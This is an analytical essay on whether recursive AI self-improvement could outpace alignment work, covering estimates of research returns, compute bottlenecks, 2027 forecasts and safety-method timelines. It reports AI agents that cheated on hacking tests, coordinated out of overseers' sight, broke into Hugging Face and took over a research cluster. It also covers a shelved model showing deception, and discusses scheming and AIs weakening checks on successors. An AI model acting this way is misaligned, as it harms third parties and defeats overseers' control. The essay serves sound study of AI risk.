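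Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli estimates that AI models' efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.36-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures gives an *r* of 1.07.

The best data come from computer chess. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test every proposed change, so there are good records of the work they put in and the playing strength they gained. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold of 1 for an explosion, but given the uncertainty, the true value could be higher than 1. Median estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1, but each relied on a single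 average growth rate. Epoch AI gave the chess result more weight and did not think the data were strong evidence for an explosion. Its estimate for the US economy as a whole was about 0.25.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) obtained higher figures for language models but distrust their measures of research effort. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas borrowed from computer vision, while counting an AI company's staff and chips misses the academic research that the company builds on.

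Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times:

- More efficient training also lets a company train a more capable model, which doubles *r* to 2.8.
- Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, raise it to 4.
- Computing power for experiments would stop growing, which lowers it to 3.
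- Researchers would no longer get ever-larger machines on which to find easy new ideas, which lowers it to 1.7.
- Returns would worsen as software approached its limits, which leaves 1.2.

Each adjustment is partly a judgement, and together they affect the result more than the data do. Without the first adjustment, the same calculation gives about 0.6.

| Estimate | Based on | Central *r* | Range |
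|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

Most of these ranges include values above and below 1, so the data do not establish whether the loop would speed up or die out.

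### How fast the loop would run

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not its initial speed. Davidson and Houlden consider an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Although this gives the company 900 times as much research labour, they expect software progress to become only about eight times as fast, with a range from two to 32.

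The gain is so much smaller because experiments still take computing power and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. In the two authors' simple formula, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 30^0.3, or 2.8. Together these make progress 15 times as fast, but the authors chose a lower figure to be conservative.

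This initial boost can matter more than *r*. They assume that software currently doubles every three months. If progress becomes eight times as fast, the first doubling takes 11 days and every time in the earlier table is divided by eight. Even with *r* at 0.7, ten doublings then take 20 months instead of 13 years. A transition within two years therefore does not require *r* above 1, if full automation brings a large enough boost and about ten doublings are enough.

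They also expect less acceleration than the simple model gives. Doubling research labour less than doubles the pace of progress, so they multiply the exponent 1/*r* − 1 by a factor that is about 0.3 on their median assumptions. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling then takes 3% less time than the last, instead of 11% less.

In their model, *r* also falls steadily as software approaches its limits, which they estimate are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. If the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away and *r* starts at 1.2, *r* drops below 1 after roughly a 50-fold improvement. So in a typical case, most of the speed comes from the initial boost rather than from later acceleration.

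The estimate of the limits is partly guesswork. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 computing operations, and they assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 to train. That suggests training could become at least 10,000 times as efficient. They think efficiency could rise even further, because people learn from only a few decades of experience, little of it relevant to their jobs.

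They give a 60% chance that the loop would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which produced mostly incoherent text, from ChatGPT. They calculate that the AI 2027 scenario fits about ten years of progress into 13 months, and they give roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that. They put little faith in the specific numbers.

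Tadepalli objects that all these calculations assume enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can perform).

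An explosion requires both AI's capability and its efficiency to improve fast enough. If AI becomes very efficient but still cannot do some essential tasks, the people doing those tasks limit the pace of progress. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company spreads the same chips over more work. On Tadepalli's central estimates, capability is improving at more than three times the necessary rate, but efficiency is improving only slightly faster than necessary. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and attributes nearly half of the uncertainty to how fast efficiency is improving.

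In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether the loop of AI improving AI can already sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research output, or raise it by about 15% per point. Reports from engineers suggested a gain of about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents, though the figure seemed to be rising. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues therefore did not think the loop was strong enough yet.

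They also describe how a strong loop could stall. Suppose two steps in building a model each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that step's computation to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. They expect AI to be better at some parts of research than others, and so to produce "growth spurts" that may not last.

### Whether computing power would hold it back

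AI research is largely experimental. Testing a new training method takes computing power, and adding a million AI researchers would not provide more of it. Many sceptics therefore think a shortage of chips would stop the loop. Training each new generation of AI can also take months, although Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient training would shorten this.

Economists would put the disagreement in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company trying to minimise its costs raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips eventually achieves almost nothing. If the two inputs have equal weight, unlimited labour can make progress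 at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times as fast as it is now:

| σ | Maximum speed of software progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to the argument that limited compute would prevent such an explosion. Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing. Applied to AI research, that figure would cap software progress at five to six times its present pace. Progress would then slow as ideas kept getting harder to find.

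In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research itself, using 27 observations of wages, staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this they estimate that σ is 2.58, which would mean that labour could readily replace chips.

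But the largest models were growing too, so an experiment at close to full scale needed more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

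Neither estimate is reliable. One lacks direct figures for each company's research computing, so it assumes that this was always a third of the amount used for training. That implies the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious problem when estimating how companies respond to the cost of those experiments. The other estimate, 2.58, uses better data, but allowing for the size of training runs changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the model were right.

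Much depends on which is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, endless acceleration requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have caused an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Some evidence suggests that large experiments matter. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

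Even if σ is exactly 1, so that no fixed maximum exists, the need for computing power weakens the loop. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing. That leaves labour as only a third of the research input, so *r* has to be cut to a third. Their language-model estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates fall below 1 as well. Davidson and Houlden adjust for the same problem but reduce *r* by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. They argue that growth in computing power has not let companies run more near-frontier experiments, so past progress cannot have depended on having more of them. The choice between these adjustments can determine whether the loop accelerates.

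In reply to the broader objection, Forethought argues that the manufacturing figures come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. It also argues that the figures measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

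Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments with the same computing power. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train, the company can run twice as many experiments on such models. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their computing needs grow as fast as those of frontier models. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This reply is good but not decisive, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same decade and may have made up for the loss.

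Finally, Forethought finds the low maximum speeds hard to believe. It thinks trillions of superintelligent researchers could probably make software progress at least ten times as fast by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. It thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. This argument relies on intuition about a kind of researcher nobody has observed, and a sceptic can still accept a low maximum.

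If Forethought's range is right, a shortage of chips would limit how far the loop could go but would hardly affect its early stages. A maximum of 30 times today's pace would allow all but the very highest of Davidson and Houlden's initial boosts, while a maximum of five or six times would rule out even their median. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would increase at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. A transition to superintelligence might need a much smaller increase, and the stock of chips would probably keep growing in the meantime.

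### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

AI 2027 describes a faster transition than its team expected on average. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo still thought 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion when the scenario came out in April 2025, but his median had moved to 2028 during the writing. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The announcement suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

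The team then lengthened its timelines around the turn of 2026, as progress fell behind the scenario. Its original forecasting model used METR's time horizons to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* introduced an improved model and slightly shorter timelines. But even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029.

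Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues said a SAR would likely arrive in 2027. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In AI 2027, AI does not speed up progress that much until five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

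Making AI progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in spring 2026 that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also needs computing power. On the same scaling, researchers would have to be roughly four times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Todd noted that the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's median settings, put takeoff about two years after progress reaches 1.2 times its earlier speed.

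Lifland and colleagues used six methods to forecast when a SAR will arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing which research to do) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster AI company staff say they work with AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
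| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of the feedback loop by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Project's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027, or later with an extra condition |

The straight-line projection of research taste gives July or September, depending on whether it includes uncertainty about the settings. The method based on the capabilities index gives December if staff accurately report their own speed, and July if AI made no meaningful difference until the past year.

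Three of the methods, those based on research taste, staff reports and Anthropic's automation figures, do not count any further acceleration from AI doing research. They do not depend on *r* being above 1, and they would be too cautious if the feedback loop is getting stronger. Davidson's simple model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if *r* is above 1, so that software progress alone can sustain an explosion. The estimates of *r* do not settle whether it is.

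The earliest date comes from the most elaborate method and deserves the most caution. The AI Futures Project's model simulates many possible futures with different settings. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026, and half of those reached a SAR by February 2027. Because the model gave such a large effect a very low probability, these runs are its extreme ones. They are a good guide if the model was sound and only its settings were too cautious, but not if the model itself was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match an effect of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

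The methods also share much of their evidence. METR's estimate and the automation figures both concern Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. So the six methods, which mostly point to 2027, are weaker evidence for that date than six independent forecasts would be.

Lifland and colleagues expect the loop to take AI from a SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). A SAR might be good at little besides AI research, but a company could have it work on building AI that is good at everything else. Mowshowitz thinks this would happen quickly, while others doubt that skill at AI research would carry over so easily to other work. The forecasters give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If a SAR arrives in mid-2027, meeting that date would leave only six months to get from the SAR to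 TED-AI.

Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Unless development slows, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks forecasters should have shifted much of the way months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the pace of their internal work. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

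In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts said superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Many forecasters were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. If METR overestimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, many of them will have to push their new dates later.

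## The case that alignment needs more time than it would get

If a SAR arrives in 2027 and superintelligence follows within a year, alignment researchers have at most two years left, and less if the SAR itself has to be trustworthy. People who doubt this is enough time give several separate reasons.

### How long safety methods have taken

One guide to the time needed is how long earlier safety methods took to get from a first paper to routine use. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training then rewards the first model for answers the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues published the method in June 2017, using it on simulated robots and video games. In January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained with RLHF the default for outside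 developers.

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a newer method, one AI reads the reasoning another writes before acting and flags signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI researchers published a study of it in March 2025. By August 2026 the company required it whenever models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluation, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

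| Method | First paper | Routine use | Time taken | Speed-up needed to fit into one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | January 2022 | 55 months | 4.6 times |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | March 2025 | August 2026 | 17 months | 1.4 times |

A one-year takeoff would have ended before either method came into routine use. The table leaves out methods that aren't yet in routine use, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

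But part of the wait for RLHF was for language models useful enough to need it, which did not exist in 2017. Companies can also move much faster when a new method fits their existing training. Anthropic published "constitutional AI", a method related to RLHF in which an AI does much of the comparing, in December 2022, and released its first Claude model three months later. If safety research sped up eightfold, as Davidson and Houlden expect software research to do under full automation, 55 months would shrink to seven. The table therefore shows that safety work would have to go faster than it usually has, not that a new method would take too long. Nobody knows how many new methods are still needed.

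### Steps that have to happen in order

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the shortage is of time for research that adding people cannot speed up. In his toy example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of them split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once, and the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. Even an unlimited workforce then needs 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24, even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

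In Soares's view, observing how existing models behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at the same time, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He points out that technical fields often form around subtly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns those ideas well enough to see past them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts that five years would be enough, however many talented people join once the danger is obvious.

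He also finds that alignment researchers do not "stack", because a new researcher with a strong vision tends to start a new line of work instead of speeding up somebody else's. Good support might make one such person twice as fast. But if every line of work takes 30 years, the first success comes about 30 years after the first person started, no matter how many others begin later.

Soares made up the lengths in these examples as illustrations. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining work is serial.

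Serial steps would also slow the capabilities research that is supposed to produce the takeoff. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing it up, coordinating it and combining the results. If this limit affects capabilities and alignment research equally, it delays superintelligence as well as alignment. Soares's argument therefore depends on alignment research being more serial than capabilities research.

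There is some reason to think alignment needs more time than a fast takeoff would allow. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes progress in AI as driven mainly by computing power, and new algorithms as largely discoveries made along the way. A company can often get a more capable model by using more chips, without understanding it any better, but nobody has a comparable way to make a model more aligned.

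But Pachocki also observes that progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. RLHF was essential to the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with models that reason in writing. So it may be impossible to start some serial steps early. If so, extra years before AGI are less useful than Soares's example suggests, and time spent working with advanced systems is more useful, but a fast takeoff provides very little of that time.

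An AI that thinks faster than people could also do serial research in fewer years. A step that takes a person 25 years would take ten months for an AI that thinks 30 times as fast, provided the step consists of thinking and people can trust the result. In *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov adds that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research could be worth starting now, because people could later hand it to AIs to continue.

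### Whether methods survive the move to stronger systems

The case for more time depends partly on the claim that existing alignment methods are not good enough. OpenAI made this claim in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), writing that methods such as RLHF "will not scale to superintelligence" because they rely on people being able to check an AI's work.

Three years later, Pachocki gave a more detailed account of how the methods fail. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is roughly whether an AI tries to accomplish its task, from value alignment, which is whether it holds principles that still guide it when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. He thinks value alignment is what matters in the long run. The main difficulty is generalisation. As models become smarter, they work with more abstract ideas in settings less like their training, and it gets harder to know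 how they will apply what they learned.

Pachocki describes two kinds of method in practical use. In the first, a grader, usually another AI, compares a model's behaviour with a written set of principles, and training rewards the model for following them. He says this can work very well in the average case. The method is brittle in situations the training did not cover, because the model may not extend the principles to them.

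The second kind relies on what a model absorbs from the text it first learns from. Developers add texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the better characters it has learned to imitate. Later training weakens this effect. If a company pushes such a model hard enough to achieve very difficult goals, the model can learn motivated reasoning, in which its thoughts still sound aligned but justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

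A takeoff would make both weaknesses worse. AI systems would be doing unfamiliar work, and companies would be training them harder on difficult goals.

Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September 2026, significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he warns that alignment may not outpace intelligence by enough. He has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, alignment work has to depend mostly on testing, and he writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on its main test, reading a model's written reasoning.

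He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also worries that nobody is prepared for what a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence would bring. Kahn reported that OpenAI made a similar admission in a second post the same day, saying it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems.

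These statements carry weight because they come from people who can see the unreleased models and whose business depends on building more of them. But they are narrower than the pessimists' claim. Pachocki thinks the problems with monitoring may be solvable, and he wants to use increasingly automated research to work on alignment while slowing down as needed.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of alignment training that covered some situations but not others came in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI has published a detailed account of it. In May, AI agents in its training runs began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service, although the company meant them to work alone. Later that month they reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw signs of both, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what the activity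 meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

The tests measured hacking ability by asking an agent to find a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck on them seldom gave up. They set up a new message board, divided the work among themselves and looked for answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, a widely used online library of AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security team to investigate, and two days later the company disclosed its part in the breach.

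The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Many already had the hidden answer, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Others refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulating a person. Pachocki cites the incident as an example of training that does not generalise, because the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into computers.

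Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the system had not gone rogue, because it had done what it was asked and cheated along the way. This is a good objection to headlines about rebellion, but it supports worrying about alignment as much as it weakens it. An agent without hostile aims can still do serious damage if it pursues an ordinary goal and ignores the limits people expect it to respect. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training then reinforced it. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

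The incident is weaker evidence about the best available methods, because much of what went wrong was a failure to apply methods OpenAI already had. It mainly involved a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, running with fewer safeguards than customers' models have. When the company later tested the model setup used in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises warnings that the company missed.

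The delay in detection is the most worrying part for the argument about time. The agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and the alert that exposed them came 54 days later. If AI progress ran at eight times its usual speed, 54 days would bring more than 14 months of progress at the usual pace. If a company took that long to notice a problem during a fast takeoff, the model responsible might already have helped to build its successors.

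### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the concerns were high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

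Three weeks earlier, Pachocki had described GPT-6 Astra as a clear improvement in alignment, but the next version was not good enough to release. Alignment evidently does not improve with every new model, even at a company working hard on it after a public failure. The persistence that makes an agent useful on long tasks had also contributed to the July break-in.

The same episode gives some support to optimists. OpenAI found the problem in testing before release and acted on it. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. If that model passed the test its predecessor failed, OpenAI needed less than two months to produce an acceptable replacement. But the model displayed these faults in testing, so the episode doesn't show how long it would take to find and correct a fault that a model could hide.

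### Whether there would be a second chance

Most engineering improves through failure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this will stop working when it matters most. They divide the future into "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from correcting it, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Researchers can develop and test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second.

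The two authors compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but conditions in space are different, and nobody can bring it back for repairs. A superintelligence would be harder still to get right, because a probe does not look for ways around its designers' precautions.

This argument raises the standard that alignment work has to meet, but it doesn't establish how many years the work needs. A developer who can repair failures only has to make them rare and limited. If one failure is final, the developer needs strong reasons for confidence before running the system, and those usually take longer to assemble than a working prototype. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to having such reasons.

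Critics can question the sharp line between before and after. If capabilities rise gradually, the first serious failures should come from systems that people can still stop. The July incident fits this pattern, since the agents did real harm but people regained control. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and changed its security and training. Several more such failures might teach developers much of what they need to know.

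How far this helps depends on whether the lessons carry over. The agents in July wrote openly about what they were doing, and people could read it afterwards. Failures like these are a poor guide to a system that is preparing what Bostrom called a treacherous turn. There is no good evidence that any current model is doing this, but that is less reassuring than it would be for most other risks, because such a model would try to hide its intentions.

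The one-chance argument does not depend on any particular date for AGI, but it is much stronger when takeoff is fast. Over ten years of gradual progress, developers might see dozens of recoverable failures and have time to learn from each. If the same progress takes one year, they may see only a few, and may still be investigating the first when it is too late to apply what they learn.

### AI researchers that shape their successors

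During a takeoff, AI systems might write their successors' training data, build the tests and judge the answers. A misaligned system in this position could pass on its aims or weaken the checks that would have exposed them. If the system was also doing most of the checking, people would find this hard to notice.

Small risks add up over several generations. Suppose a takeoff involves ten handovers, and each has a 95% chance of producing a successor that people can still rely on. If failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If people repair half of the failures, it rises to about 78%. At 99% per handover, it is about 90% even without repairs. These numbers are only illustrative, but reliability that seems adequate for a single product may be inadequate for a chain of them, which makes it valuable to be able to repair mistakes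 along the way.

A misaligned AI would have some difficulty passing on its aims, because it would face its own alignment problem. If people don't know how to give a stronger system particular goals, the AI may not know either, and it might even prefer to slow AI development. That would make a deliberate takeover by a line of AI systems with the same aims less likely, but it would not make the resulting superintelligence safe for people, since its aims might not match anyone's.

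In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked what a company should do if it takes this danger seriously and has almost no time. He considered it plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability, and that by 2028 companies would have between 10,000 and a million such systems. He imagined a company that believed this and would follow his plan, but would not accept a delay of more than three months.

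He set two minimum conditions. First, the company must protect its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough to resist most operations by the world's most capable hackers. If someone steals the weights, or the model copies itself elsewhere, nobody can guarantee that the safety measures are still in use. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully "scheming", meaning secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing cooperative. If a company can't detect scheming, it must at least be able to stop the scheme from working.

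Hobbhahn assumed that existing tools would improve but that no major scientific breakthroughs would come in time. He therefore wanted companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable and honest, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary use. He also wanted close monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions, and precautions that would still work if that reasoning could not be trusted. He compared these measures to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before anyone has thought about seatbelts or airbags.

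Hobbhahn's plan makes the task before the deadline much smaller. By 2027, a company would need one AI system that can do research and that it could trust, or at least safely contain, but it would not yet need to know how to align superintelligence. The system would then help with the remaining alignment work. Hobbhahn hoped it might compress 100 years of human safety research into less than one year, but he did not think his suggestions were anywhere near sufficient.

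In the discussion below *What's the short timeline plan?*, one reader objected that the plan treated too many measures as essential. The reader argued that a company monitoring honest, readable reasoning would very likely prevent successful scheming without a second line of defence. Hobbhahn replied that omitting some measures would not make catastrophe certain, but that the risk would be far higher than people should accept. Another reader pointed out that Hobbhahn had assumed governments would not step in, which excluded some of the most useful measures.

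By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was not close to meeting the two conditions. Its agents had taken full control of one of its research clusters, which suggests that it could not have kept out a determined attacker with equally capable AI. Hobbhahn had recommended the most sensitive monitors for agents working inside AI companies. Eighteen months later, OpenAI had such monitors but was not running them on the tests that led to the break-in. The company closed this particular gap within weeks by making the monitors compulsory.

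Hobbhahn's assumption about breakthroughs has held up fairly well in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. If researchers could fully explain how a model works, they could look for hidden aims directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from this goal. Full explanations had proved difficult to obtain, and the team would focus on safety work that could help within 18 months.

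The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The decision suggests that one of the most thorough ways of checking a model will not be ready for a takeoff in 2027 or 2028. It also shows a leading team choosing its work to fit a short deadline, which may produce useful tools sooner but leave slower, more fundamental research undone.

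None of this evidence shows that alignment cannot be solved in two years. The July break-in, the shelved model and the change at Anthropic show how far the methods had come by the end of 2026, but they are little help in predicting how fast the methods could improve, especially if many more people and AI systems worked on them.

### Testing under competitive pressure

An adequate alignment method is useless if a company does not take the time to apply it. Suppose a company leads its closest rival by one month and needs six weeks to test a new model properly. If the company runs the full test and the rival does not wait, the company loses its lead. The temptation to cut testing short grows during a takeoff, when a month's delay means giving up far more progress. Testing is easy to cut because the delay is obvious immediately, while the benefit is usually that nothing goes wrong.

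OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented example of a safety promise that lost out to other priorities. The company announced the team on 5 July 2023, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher, test it by checking whether the team's methods caught deliberately misaligned models, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the AI researcher's work.

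The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised share. Company leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

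The promise had also been vague. One of the six said the company never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth. A low share in the first year was consistent with the last interpretation. But Tech Brew reports that the *New Yorker* later found the team got only around 1–2%, on old hardware, and once OpenAI disbanded the team, it could no longer give it the rest.

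OpenAI continued to do safety research, and said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would not be isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, takes this defence seriously, though he thinks critics had good reason to be sceptical. Altman and Brockman argued at the time for rigorous testing of models under development and a close link between safety and capability work. That approach later contributed to monitoring tools that the company now relies on, but it is less suited to the team's original task of preparing for systems that did not yet exist.

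Competition also affects which abilities companies develop first. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he is not claiming that accelerating AI research is the right choice for everyone collectively. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, would prefer AI that was worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or medicine, but thinks competitive pressure pushes the other way.

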